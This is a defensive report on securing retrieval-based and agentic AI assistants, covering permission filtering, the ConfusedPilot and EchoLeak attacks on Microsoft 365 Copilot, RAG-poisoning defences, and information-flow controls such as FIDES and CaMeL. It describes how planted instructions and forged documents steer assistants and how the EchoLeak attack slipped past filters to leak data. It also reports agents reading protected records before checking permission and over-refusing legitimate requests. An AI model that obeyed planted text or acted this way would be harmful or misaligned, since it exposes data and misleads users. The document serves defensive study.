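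Filtering after the search avoids this problem because the filter can consult the current permissions, but it may have little left to return. Suppose the system needs *k* chunks and fetches *αk* to allow for losses. As *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) works out, it falls short whenever the forbidden share of the fetched chunks exceeds

1 − 1/*α*

If a system fetches 25 chunks to find five that the user is allowed to read, it will have too few when more than 80% of them are forbidden. This can easily happen when a junior employee asks about a subject covered mostly in restricted files, even if they can read most of the corpus.

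Arceo and Narsing measured the loss as recall, the share of the five best permitted chunks that the search found. Recall was 100% with 100 chunks in the index, 10% with 1,000 and 0.2% with 50,000. It fell in exact proportion as the index grew, which suggests that the set of documents was artificial, so a real system would probably lose less. But *CHSR-RRF* (2026) found a similar drop in a system for schools, where the filter enforced the curriculum instead of secrecy. About 76% of the unfiltered results were outside the curriculum. Filtering them out after the search scored zero on every retrieval measure, while applying the same rule before the search gave usable results.

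A late filter also lets the search service handle forbidden text before discarding it. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which this design exposed unauthorized passages on 86.1% of queries. The figure presumably counts passages the search fetched, since Arceo and Narsing's late filter let none reach the user. Fetching these passages still matters if the service logs them or sends them to an outside company's model for reranking.

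Separate indexes avoid both problems but need more storage, because a document that five roles can read has to appear in five indexes. In experiments in *HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025), one index per role took 27 times as much storage as a single shared index. *HoneyBee* proposes a compromise that groups roles with similar permissions and duplicates only some documents. It answered queries up to six times faster than searching a shared index and then filtering the results, and used 1.4 times as much storage as the shared index.

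Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, improved on this with a method that was 9 to 43 times faster than HoneyBee when each query came from a single role. They also give a simple way to judge when a shared index is wasteful. For a given role, the search has to consider more candidates by a factor of

*λ* = (vectors in the index) / (vectors in the index that the role may read)

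*λ* is 20 for a role that can read 5% of the index and rounds up to 2 for one that can read 80%. In the second case, a shared index with a filter is likely to be more efficient than several separate ones. Many vector indexes are graphs that link similar vectors, and Han and colleagues warn that removing a role's vectors from one large graph when permissions change can break the links and force a complete rebuild. With separate indexes, the software has to repair only the affected ones.

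The last method is to check with the source system, such as the company's file server, whether this user can currently open each candidate. Measurements of this method seem scarce. In Arceo and Narsing's setup, one call to the identity service took about 14 milliseconds. At that speed, checking 25 candidates one after another would take about 350 milliseconds, though a system that accepts them as a batch would need only one call.

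A sensible approach is to filter by the copied permissions during the search, then check the few remaining chunks against the live permissions. The live check prevents an out-of-date copy from revealing documents that the user has lost the right to read. The copy can still hide a document that the user has just gained the right to read, which is a nuisance.

Whichever method an organization chooses, the database should enforce the access rule if it can. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated typical bugs in filters that programmers write into each application. Two queries in 1,000 leaked, compared with none when the database filtered the rows. That leak rate depends on which bugs the test included, but a rule in one place is easier to get right than a rule in every application. Using a model to infer permissions seems to make filtering worse. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe one such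 filter that scored 0.89 on a combined measure of misses and false alarms, slightly below the 0.93 to 0.94 of a simple fixed filter.

Some agents query a database directly, so there are no chunks to filter. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) recommends checking which customer, business area and fields the user may see, outside the model and before the query runs. An agent's clarifying questions can also leak data. If an employee asks about "Smith" and the agent offers a list of every customer with that name, it has revealed who those customers are.

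### Whose rights an agent should use

When an agent runs under its own account, everyone who can talk to it can use that account's access rights. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. Even an honest employee may ask for a record without knowing it is off limits.

One approach is to let the agent judge each request. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested how well current models do this on 100 tasks. Each task had two versions with the same request, such as paying an invoice to a new recipient, but the company's records permitted it in only one of them. A model passed only if it did the permitted work and caused no harm in either version. The best of 11 model configurations, GPT 6.2 Astra, passed 59.8% of the time, and Gemini 4 Neon passed 59.3%.

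The model Neon never carried out a forbidden action, but in 34% of the forbidden cases it opened a protected record before checking whether it was allowed to, then refused the request. Another model, Astra, seldom opened records too early but refused 32% of legitimate requests. Across all 11 configurations, 78% of violations in the forbidden cases were premature reads. Checking only whether an agent refused can therefore miss a breach, because the record it opened is already in its context and perhaps in its logs.

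These scores probably understate how models do on ordinary work, because Zhao and Lin used earlier trials to choose hard tasks, and 42 of the 100 tasks restricted reading. In a second set of tasks, fixed in advance, they told four models which checks to make without revealing the results. Success rates on the 12 tasks with restricted records rose from 31–86% to 97–100%. Naming the checks in an agent's standing instructions is therefore worthwhile, but even occasional failures are unacceptable for a payroll file. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends putting a deterministic broker, which is ordinary software that applies fixed rules, between agents and sensitive systems that lack good controls of their own.

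Using the requester's rights fixes the warehouse worker's question about salaries. But it also means that an agent working for the finance director can open everything the director can, even when the task is to book a train. A better rule takes only what both may do:

rights(session) = rights(user) ∩ rights(agent)

The shop's refund assistant would not have permission to retrieve payroll data, whoever used it. A job that runs at night without a user needs its own account, with access only to the data it needs.

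When one agent passes work to another, the access rights can shrink but must not grow, a rule that *MasDrift* (2026) builds into one of its defences. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) adds that each agent needs its own identity and that the records should show every handover. The organization also has to decide when to check rights again. If a task starts on Monday and the user loses access on Tuesday, a single check at the start would let the agent keep reading until it finished.

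The hardest case is an agent that works for several people at once. In a group chat, the rights of the person who asked are too broad, because everyone present sees the answer. Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, labels each stored item with the people who were present when the agent learned it. With *V* as the people present now and *A* as the item's audience, the agent may use the item only if

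*V* ⊆ *A*

A summary of several items may be shown only to people who are allowed to see all the items it draws on. If the software cannot identify someone in the conversation, the agent may use only public items.

Liu tested this on 10,000 invented conversation histories. A memory without labels put forbidden items into 82% of the prompts it assembled, while the labelled versions put them into none of 200,000. The labels also improved recall by 30 percentage points, because forbidden facts about other people no longer took up space in the results. The protection depends on the email or chat service identifying people correctly, so anyone using a stolen account would get everything its owner could see.

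### Permissions inside a trained model

Permission checks can't withhold what a fine-tuned model learned from a particular file, because training blends all the files into the same weights. Arceo and Narsing acknowledge that their design protects only what goes into the prompt. Training a separate model for each group of users would solve the problem, but they consider that impractical at scale.

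Researchers have tried to build models that apply permissions themselves, sometimes called permissioned models. One approach trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on each department's files and loads only the adapters that match the user's permissions. An adapter that is not loaded cannot leak what it learned. The main objection, raised in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), is that computing and maintenance needs grow with the number of roles. Ten departments need ten adapters, but they would need 1,023 if every combination of departments required its own.

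The alternative is to leave everything in one model and control its behaviour. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) trains a model to reason about permission, on the grounds that models otherwise tend to use whatever information they have. The activation-space method, which needs no fine-tuning, and *Permit* (2026) instead work on the model's internal activity as it answers. These methods are easier to extend to new roles, but the restricted information stays in the weights and is protected only while the model behaves as intended. They therefore can't replace keeping restricted files out of training.

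### Three failures in Microsoft 365 Copilot

The best-documented failures all concern Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's email and files. This is probably more because many companies and researchers use it than because it is unusually vulnerable.

*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack by an employee who may share files but has no special rights. In its example, a fictional saleswoman, Eve, shared a false sales report with a director. At first the attack failed because Copilot presented both the false and genuine reports, with links to each. When Eve added a sentence stating that her report overrode all others, Copilot used only hers. Another sentence stopped it from citing the source. When she marked her report as confidential, Copilot refused to discuss the subject, even though the genuine report was available.

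File permissions worked as intended, since Eve was entitled to share her document and the director was entitled to read it. But Copilot failed to separate data from instructions. It also kept using a false report for about 42 seconds after Eve deleted it, and information removed from a genuine document for up to 183 seconds. Those delays are long enough to leak a file that someone shared by mistake and quickly withdrew. Microsoft has changed Copilot since 2024, so the exact sentences and delays may no longer apply.

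*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs an attack of the same name that required no access to the company. The security firm Aim Security developed the attack and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. An outsider sends an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, the search retrieves the email along with internal files. Copilot follows the instructions and puts confidential details into the web address of an image. The employee's software tries to load the image, which sends the details to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

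Three controls failed in turn. A filter for prompt injection missed the instructions because they were worded like an ordinary request to a person. Another filter removed outside links from answers but missed a less common way of writing them. The software would load images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it received. The underlying problem was a design that put a stranger's email and internal files in the same prompt.

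Permission-aware retrieval was working, but it did not prevent the theft because Copilot was reading with the employee's own rights. It did limit the attacker to what that employee could open. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft fixed it in May 2025 and knew of no attacks on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's research agent. ShadowLeak sent data out from the service's own computers, where a company's monitoring might never detect it.

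The third failure was an ordinary programming error. From January 2026, Copilot Chat summarized emails labeled confidential even when a customer had set a rule to prevent it. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* reports that the error affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers noticed it on January 21, and Microsoft was rolling out a fix by February 10.

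The emails were in users' own folders, so the published accounts do not show that anyone read mail they could not already open. The code that should have kept labelled text away from the assistant failed. That is still serious for a company that promised a client never to process its documents with AI. To catch such failures, a test with a marked document, like the one for restricted folders, has to cover every kind of folder and every application.

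Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test run after the code error was fixed. Asked about an invented "Project Bunny" that a labelled email mentioned, Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. The rule protected the content, but the reply confirmed that the project existed. Merely confirming a planned takeover or round of redundancies could be damaging, so an assistant should give the same reply for a restricted document as for a missing one.

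### Whether read controls help against poisoning

Read controls limit the harm from a planted document in two ways. If only the buying team can read a folder, a forged document in it can mislead only that team. If a planted instruction takes control of an agent, the agent can leak only what its current session is allowed to read. Write permissions are still needed to keep planted documents out.

RoyChowdhury and colleagues provide limited direct evidence that restricting what an attacker can read can delay an attack without stopping it. When they cut the number of relevant documents the attacker could read from 500 to 250, Copilot took 587 seconds instead of 336 to start giving the false answer.

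Read controls can even help a forger, because they filter out correct documents that contradict the false one if the user isn't allowed to read them. Suppose only the buying team can read the genuine list of wholesale prices, and someone puts a false list on the staff wiki. The assistant may find both lists when a buyer asks about a price, but it can find only the false one when a salesperson asks. An operator who tests important questions only from an administrator's account would miss this problem, so it makes sense to repeat the tests from an ordinary account in each role.

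## Handling web pages and other content nobody has vetted

Some agents are useful only if they can read text written by strangers. The shop's buying assistant compares prices on other companies' websites, and its support assistant reads customers' emails and attachments. Banning unvetted material would shut both down. Quarantine keeps a support ticket from influencing answers to other customers, but the assistant handling that ticket still has to read it.

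An organization can screen the passages an agent retrieves and check them against each other before the model answers. It can also let unvetted text inform answers but not trigger actions. Screening is meant to keep answers true, while restricting actions limits the damage when a false claim or planted instruction gets through.

### Screening by clustering and voting

An attacker who plants several texts for one question usually has a language model write them all, so they tend to resemble each other more than genuine passages do. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) exploits this resemblance. Its software sorts the vectors of the retrieved passages into two groups, then compares the wording within the group whose members are most alike. It discards that group unless the wording overlaps little, in which case the group may contain one planted text and some genuine ones.

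The model then writes out relevant information from its training and compares it with the remaining passages. It drops irrelevant or conflicting passages and answers from whichever source it rates as more reliable.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a system that relies on voting instead. It retrieves ten passages and answers the question separately from each one. Software counts how many answers contain each keyword and drops the rare keywords. The model then writes its final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again. One planted passage can therefore affect only one of the ten votes, however persuasive it is.

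That limit makes a proof possible, most simply for multiple-choice questions. Suppose the system retrieves *k* passages, of which *k*′ are planted. Let *v*₁ be the votes for the leading answer among the genuine passages and *v*₂ the votes for the runner-up. The attacker can add at most *k*′ votes to the runner-up, so the leading answer is certain to win if

*v*₁ − *v*₂ > *k*′.

An attacker who plants one passage can force a tie in a four-to-three vote but can't change the outcome of a five-to-two vote, which would only narrow to five to three.

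Xiang and colleagues proved a minimum accuracy of 69% to 71% on multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% on short-answer ones when one of ten passages was planted, even by an attacker who knew everything about the system. When they ran attacks, at most 15% succeeded. But the guarantee weakens as the number of planted passages grows, and disappears when they are half the total.

It also requires several genuine passages that answer the question. Xiang and colleagues used Google Search results, where many pages may repeat the same fact. If a shop keeps only one copy of its returns policy, one forged copy is enough to tie the vote.

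Zhou and colleagues compared both methods on Natural Questions, using Llama 3.1 8B and retrieving five passages. The attack success rates were:

| Planted texts among the five | No defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG, clustering only | TrustRAG, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 50% | 9% |
| 3 | 97% | 63% | 3% | 1% |
| 5 | 98% | 83% | 6% | 2% |

Clustering does little against a single planted text, which has no near-copies to cluster with. In that case, TrustRAG relies mostly on comparing the retrieved passages with the model's memory. Even with five planted texts, the complete system answered 83% of questions correctly, and most of those answers presumably came from memory because the retrieved passages were false. Like AstuteRAG, TrustRAG should therefore help much less with private facts such as a shop's returns period.

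TrustRAG roughly doubled answering time. Estimates for RobustRAG range from 1.2 times the usual time in its inventors' tests to 12 times in Zhou and colleagues' tests, so an operator would have to measure the delay on their own system.

### Bad answers prevented and bad answers introduced

A lower total of bad answers can hide questions that a defence made worse. To find them, Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, put each question to a system under four matched conditions, with clean or poisoned passages and with the defence on or off. Everything else stayed the same. For TrustRAG, the number of answers containing the attacker's false claim, out of 100 HotpotQA questions, was:

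| Retrieved passages | Defence off | Defence on |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17 | 29 |
| Including up to one planted passage | 60 | 60 |

TrustRAG prevented 20 bad answers and apparently introduced 20 others, so the total did not change. Counting only the prevented answers would suggest that it stopped a third of the attacks.

Subtracting the clean results can be just as misleading. Under attack, there were 60 bad answers both with and without the defence. When nobody was attacking, there were 17 without the defence and 29 with it. Subtraction therefore shows poisoning adding 43 bad answers without the defence and 31 with it, but the apparent improvement of 12 comes entirely from the extra bad answers when nobody was attacking.

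These counts use string matching, the same lenient rule as in the PoisonedRAG experiment. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 changed answers and confirmed 16 of the 20 preventions but only 6 of the 20 introductions. In the other 14, the model mentioned the false claim while questioning or rejecting it. So TrustRAG helped, but it also misled the model on six questions where the attack would otherwise have failed.

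String matching especially overstates TrustRAG's failures because its answers are long, with a median of about 170 words on a separate set of clean questions, and a long answer has more room to mention a claim and dismiss it. String matching can also make a defence look too good. An early version of Dahal and Xiong's software saved only the first line of each RobustRAG answer. The false claim appeared in 23 of the 100 first lines, compared with 60 of the complete answers.

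They therefore had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each answer endorsed the false claim. With one planted passage, the results per 100 questions were:

| Defence | HotpotQA, claim appears | HotpotQA, claim endorsed | Natural Questions, claim appears | Natural Questions, claim endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 35 | 64 | 42 |
| RobustRAG, keyword version | 60 | 34 | 42 | 20 |
| Prompt urging caution | 72 | 61 | 70 | 55 |
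| TrustRAG | 60 | 11 | 46 | 7 |

On Natural Questions, RobustRAG scores slightly better than TrustRAG by string matching but clearly worse by endorsement. RobustRAG may have done badly on HotpotQA because it processes passages one at a time, and those questions often need facts from two.

Simply telling the model to be careful about unreliable evidence worsened results on both datasets. The cause is unclear, and when measured by string matching, the worse result on Natural Questions could be due to chance. Still, an operator should test such an instruction before relying on it, even if it looks harmless.

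Endorsement is the better measure of harm, but the judge often gave no verdict. In a blind check of 95 answers, it agreed with human readers on 64, disagreed on 5 and left 26 undecided. It left an even larger share undecided when checking whether TrustRAG's answers were correct with nothing poisoned, giving no verdict on 147 of 200 HotpotQA answers. TrustRAG may therefore avoid endorsing false claims partly by being vague.

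Dahal and Xiong also adapted the defences to a common test system built on Llama 3 8B, so the original versions might perform differently. The method is more useful than the ranking because an operator can save the same four answers for a hundred important questions, then read every case where the defence changed the result.

### Detecting unusual retrieval scores

Some detectors use only the retrieval scores. A planted passage that copies the question may score far above the genuine ones, so the software measures the gap between the scores, or their spread, and refuses to answer if the figure exceeds a limit. Dahal and Xiong set the limits so that about 1% of clean questions would trigger a refusal.

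The gap and spread detectors each caught 59 of the 60 bad answers on HotpotQA when one passage was planted, but neither caught any of the 96 when five were planted. The five planted passages filled the results and all scored highly, so none stood out. Even when Dahal and Xiong accepted false alarms on 20% of clean questions, no detector caught more than 4 of the 96. The gap detector also failed with another model, Mistral 7B, where it went from catching 78 of 80 bad answers to none of 100.

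On Natural Questions, the detectors caught only about half the bad answers even with one planted passage, so the 59 out of 60 result is close to a best case.

In all 96 cases, at least one of the attacker's five passages was enough by itself to make the model produce the false claim. The extra passages crowded out genuine text and, as a side effect, hid the attack. Clustering has the opposite weakness because it works against several similar texts but not against one, so it may be worth running both defenses.

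### A second search for evidence

A newer defence, *ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), first removes passages that share too few or too many words with the question. This is a two-sided version of the admission filter that attackers could evade by copying fewer words. The model answers separately from each remaining passage, and the software searches again for evidence about each answer, excluding the passages that produced the answers. The model then discards unsupported claims and combines the rest with its own knowledge.

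Wei and colleagues planted five texts per question and mixed three attack methods so that the texts would not all look alike. With Llama 3.1 8B, they found these attack success rates, using GPT-4o to judge the meaning of each answer:

| Defence | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | Answering time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 64% | 66% | 1× |
| RobustRAG | 84% | 58% | 56% | 3.4× |
| TrustRAG | 21% | 13% | 14% | 1.9× to 2.0× |
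| ShieldRAG | 14% | 5% | 10% | 4.6× to 4.9× |

ShieldRAG is the most robust of the four, but the questions cover public facts, and much of its success may come from what the model memorized in training. Under this heavy attack, it answered 57%, 77% and 80% of the questions correctly, about as well as the same model did without retrieving anything (56%, 81% and 82%).

The second search provides some of the protection. Leaving out the passage in which the model writes down its own knowledge raised the attack success rate on Natural Questions from 5% to 14%, still far below the 64% with no defence. But the model could still draw on its memory while answering, so the test does not show how ShieldRAG would handle a private fact.

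Wei and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the word-overlap limits and rewrote the planted texts to fit them. Ten rewrites per question raised the attack's success rate on HotpotQA from 20% to 27%. The attacker did not see the final answers, and one who could try questions and adjust the texts might do better. The results are also totals, so readers cannot tell from them how many good answers ShieldRAG spoiled.

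### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

All these filters depend on a model or a statistic that an attacker can study. Information-flow control uses ordinary software to allow or block an action based on labels on the data, regardless of how persuasive the text is.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent of this kind built at Microsoft. FIDES gives each piece of data a secrecy label and a trust label, which derived data inherits in the same way as grades. Under these rules, one web page would lower the trust of an ordinary agent's whole conversation and rule out any important action afterwards.

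FIDES avoids this by hiding the page from the model that plans the work. When a tool returns text that is less trusted than the conversation, the software stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. If the user asks to have three emails summarized and the summary sent to a colleague, the planning model can arrange this without reading the emails. It passes the variable to an isolated model that has no tools, then passes the summary to the email tool. A hidden instruction in an email cannot change the recipient, because the planning model chose the recipient from the user's request.

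When the next step depends on what the text contains, such as whether an email asks for a meeting, the software can restrict the isolated model's answer to yes or no, or to a short list of options. A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so a yes or no carries at most one bit, which is too little to contain an instruction. The sender can still influence which answer the model gives.

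Before each action, the software applies two rules:

- An action with consequences may go ahead only if the decision to take it is trusted. A stricter version also requires every value in it, such as a recipient or an amount, to be trusted.
- Data may go out only if everyone who will receive it is allowed to read it, the same test that audience labels apply to an agent's memory.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, uses a similar division. As TechSpot describes it, a privileged model turns the user's request into a short program without seeing any untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from, and blocks a risky action or asks the user to confirm it. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison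 (2025) welcomed it after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress".

CaMeL's rules apply to individual steps. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that they cannot naturally express a requirement about a whole task, such as "every change of address must eventually be followed by a confirmation letter". *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python that is hard to analyse in advance, which prevents strong guarantees about where data can flow.

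### What the controls guarantee and what they cost

Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, meaning the agent never directly copies secret data to where an unauthorized person can see it. The proof does not cover what an observer could infer from the agent's behaviour. If the agent emails a supplier only when a confidential stock figure is low, the supplier can learn something about the stock level from the email's arrival. Preventing every such inference would mean forbidding the agent almost any visible action after it had read a secret.

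FIDES was tested on AgentDojo, a collection of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted instructions. After corrections to the automatic scoring, 152 attacks had succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its rules switched off. With the rules on, none succeeded against either agent.

That perfect score depends on the labels being correct. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the collection used it, so they labelled the data knowing where the attacks were. An organization has to guess which fields attackers will use, and any field it wrongly marks as trusted has no protection.

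The cost was high. With GPT-4o and no attacks, the agents completed these shares of the tasks:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no rules | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary, with rules | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, with rules | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Completion averaged 84% for the unprotected agent and 50% for FIDES, with the four settings weighted equally. Costa and colleagues also report a smaller loss, 6.3%, for a stronger model, o1, with the rules switched off.

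A better model recovers some of the lost tasks because it makes fewer mistakes with variables. Using o1 raised FIDES's completion of travel tasks from 41% to 68%, and current models would probably do better. But a better model cannot recover tasks that the rules are supposed to block. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is what an attacker wants an agent to do.

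*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports the same trade-off in its reruns of CaMeL. With the rules off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. Turning the rules on blocked every attack but caused what the paper calls a "utility collapse". The reruns also show that separating the two models is not enough. When a user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, the agent wrote a program that turned each instruction into a tool call, which gave the file's author control of the tools.

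### A supplier's new bank details

Suppose a buyer at the shop asks an agent when a supplier will deliver an order. An intruder has edited the supplier's delivery page to add that the company has changed banks and that customers should update its account number before paying. An ordinary agent might obey. With information-flow control, the work could go like this:

| Step | Trust in the decision | Trust in the data | Result |
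|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer asks for the delivery date, and the software stores the page in a variable | High | Low | The planning model never reads the page |
| An isolated model extracts the date | High | Low | The agent reports the date and names the page |
| The buyer asks the agent to enter the account number from the page | High | Low | The software blocks the change |
| An accounts clerk phones the supplier on a number already on file and enters the account number they give | High | High | A second person approves, and the agent makes the change |

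The buyer's request in the third step is the most dangerous because it is genuine, so a rule that checked only who made the decision would let it through, along with the intruder's account number. Costa and colleagues say the rules in their tests don't check the values in a tool call, so a shop that copied those rules could lose money this way. The shop needs a separate rule for each kind of value, so that the text of a message can come from a web page but an account number cannot.

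Asking the buyer to confirm the change adds little if they have just seen the new account number on the supplier's website. Using the isolated model to check whether the page announces a new account does not help either, because the intruder wrote the announcement. The clerk's phone call works because the intruder does not control the phone number on file.

### False answers that people act on

Suppose the buyer asks whether the supplier's payment details have changed. The agent says yes, and the buyer opens the payment system and enters the new number by hand. The agent took no action, so the software had nothing to block. FIDES normally treats answers to the user as having no consequences, although an operator can apply the rules to them too. Costa and colleagues also acknowledge that a planted instruction can corrupt the isolated model's work, for example by making it return an empty summary.

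Costa and colleagues' count of zero successful attacks leaves out this kind of harm. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded 20 successful attacks against the ordinary agent with rules and 3 against FIDES, but they dismissed all of them after reading the results. Some were attempts that the rules had blocked, but the dismissed categories also include attacks that changed only the agent's text. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes a case in CaMeL's tests where the agent quoted planted hotel reviews word for word. Excluding such cases is fair in a test of whether an attacker can take over an agent, but a traveller who relies on the planted reviews could still book the wrong hotel.

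Screening is also weakest for unvetted content. A supplier's account number may appear on only one page, so RobustRAG has no answers from other pages to weigh against it, and the model has no memorized number to compare it with. The agent can at least attribute the claim instead of repeating it as fact, for example by writing "The supplier's website gives a new account number, which nobody here has checked." That statement is true even if the page is forged, and it gives the buyer a reason to phone the supplier.

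## Controlling where training data comes from

Software can prevent a suspicious web page from influencing an agent's decisions, but it cannot filter out what the model learned from such pages in training. How much an organization can do about the latter depends on how much of the training it does itself.

| Organization | What it can control | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory that pretrains on the web | Which pages it keeps, how it filters them, and what it uses in the later stages | The intentions of millions of strangers who wrote the pages |
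| A company that fine-tunes a bought model | Its own examples, its suppliers, and the models that write its synthetic data | The base model, and work that suppliers do out of sight |
| A company that only uses someone else's model | Which model and version it runs, the contract, and what the model may do | All the training data |

The shop is in the last row if it runs its assistant on a bought model. It can prefer a developer that publishes its training data, though few leading developers do. It can also keep using a tested version until it has tested the next one, and restrict the actions the model can take. If it runs the weights on its own computers, it can compare their fingerprint with the approved one before each update, as OWASP recommends.

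### The arithmetic of reading

A laboratory cannot have people read its pretraining text. Alibaba trained its 2025 model Qwen3 8B on 36 trillion tokens, according to Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*. At about 0.75 words per token, that is 27 trillion words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year gets through 30 million words, so one reading would take

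27 trillion / 30 million = 900,000 working years.

Reading every document would cost $36 billion at $40,000 a year per reader. Reading one in a thousand would still take 900 working years, and the sample would have only a 22% chance of including at least one of 250 planted documents.

### Snapshots, blocklists and filters

A cheaper control is a fixed snapshot, a saved copy of the dataset with a fingerprint for every document. The developer then knows that it trained the model on the same text it checked. If a document later turns out to be malicious, the developer can also find out whether it was in the training data. Storing the snapshot is practical, since 36 trillion tokens take up roughly 150 terabytes.

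However, a snapshot preserves any poisoned text that was online when it was taken. A developer could compare two snapshots taken a few weeks apart and keep only the text that appears in both. That should remove a malicious Wikipedia edit that volunteers soon reversed, but not a planted page that stays online.

A source blocklist excludes websites with a bad record, such as the Pravda network. It takes almost no resources to run, but an attacker can get around it by registering a new domain or by posting comments on a respectable site, which is the method HALFLIFE measured.

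Automated filters screen the text itself. The best public figures on how much compute they use come from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study that aimed to stop a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. The software first searched every document for listed keywords, and about 92% of documents passed. The rest could go to a small model that classified them by meaning.

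For the main pretraining stage, the team cautiously removed every document the keyword list caught, or 8.42% of the total. In the smaller stage that followed, the classifier cut the share removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. The filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests and resisted relearning the removed subject through 10,000 steps of further training on it.

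The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors, or 2,880 processor-hours, which would cost about $7,000 at an assumed $2.50 an hour. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computation that went into training, and the whole pipeline used less than 1%. The percentage should be lower for larger models, because training on a document takes more computation as the model grows, while classifying it takes the same amount. For a model with ten times as many parameters trained on the same text, the classifier's share would be about 0.08%.

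More careful screening takes far more compute. A model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter to read a token and six to train on it, so screening all the data once with a model as large as the new one would add about a third to the compute used for training.

The work by O'Brien and colleagues is good evidence that filtering is practical, but weak evidence that it would find poisoned documents. They knew what they were looking for and built their keyword list from 24,453 documents on the subject. A developer looking for a backdoor knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour it causes. Missed documents also matter more when the data is poisoned. Removing 99% of the text on a subject may well keep a model from learning it, but an attacker who needs 250 documents to get past the same filter can plant 25,000.

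### Corpora built only from traceable sources

People can cover more data by checking whole sources than by checking individual documents. Kandpal and colleagues built the Common Pile, an eight-terabyte collection, from 30 sources whose licences they could establish. It includes research papers, patents, court decisions, old books and government documents. For web pages, software searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl for pages with a Creative Commons licence, and people then checked the 1,000 domains that supplied the most text. The team left out several well-known sources with unreliable licence records, and avoided text written by language models.

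To test the collection, they trained Comma, a model with 7 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. It beat older models of the same size and training budget on more than half of the benchmarks. It was strong on academic knowledge and code but weaker on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday common sense, possibly because the collection has few personal blogs or hobby sites.

The larger problem is that there is too little text of this kind. To train a second version on two trillion tokens, the team had to repeat some sources as many as 16 times. Qwen3 8B, which was trained on 18 times as much text, did better on most tests. A laboratory that wants a leading model therefore probably cannot use only this kind of text throughout pretraining. It could do so in the last stages, which use perhaps 100 billion tokens and in which each document has more influence.

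Traceable text also isn't necessarily trustworthy. Kandpal and colleagues chose sources by licence, regardless of who could contribute to them, so the Common Pile contains Stack Exchange answers, GitHub comments and wikis. All of these would get a low trust grade on the shop's scale.

### What audits of dataset records found

Companies that fine-tune often start from public datasets, which are poorly documented. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI researchers and lawyers, traced 1,858 fine-tuning datasets to their origins. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that the sites hosting them gave no licence for more than 70%. Of the licences analysed on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets, 66% were in the wrong category of permitted use, often a more permissive one than the author had chosen. The team cut the share with no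 known licence to 30% by searching papers and code repositories by hand, which showed that much of the missing information existed but had not been kept with the data.

A larger audit followed, covering 3,916 text, speech and video datasets. Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, compared each dataset's own licence with the terms of the sources it came from. Measured by the amount of content, the shares with a non-commercial restriction were:

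| Type of data | In the dataset's licence | In the terms of at least one source |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 21% | 99.8% |
| Speech | 26% | 78% |
| Video | 33% | 99% |

Hidden restrictions on text datasets often came from companies such as OpenAI, whose models had written some of the examples and whose terms forbid using that output to build a competitor. A buyer who read only the dataset's licence might not learn that a model had written part of it.

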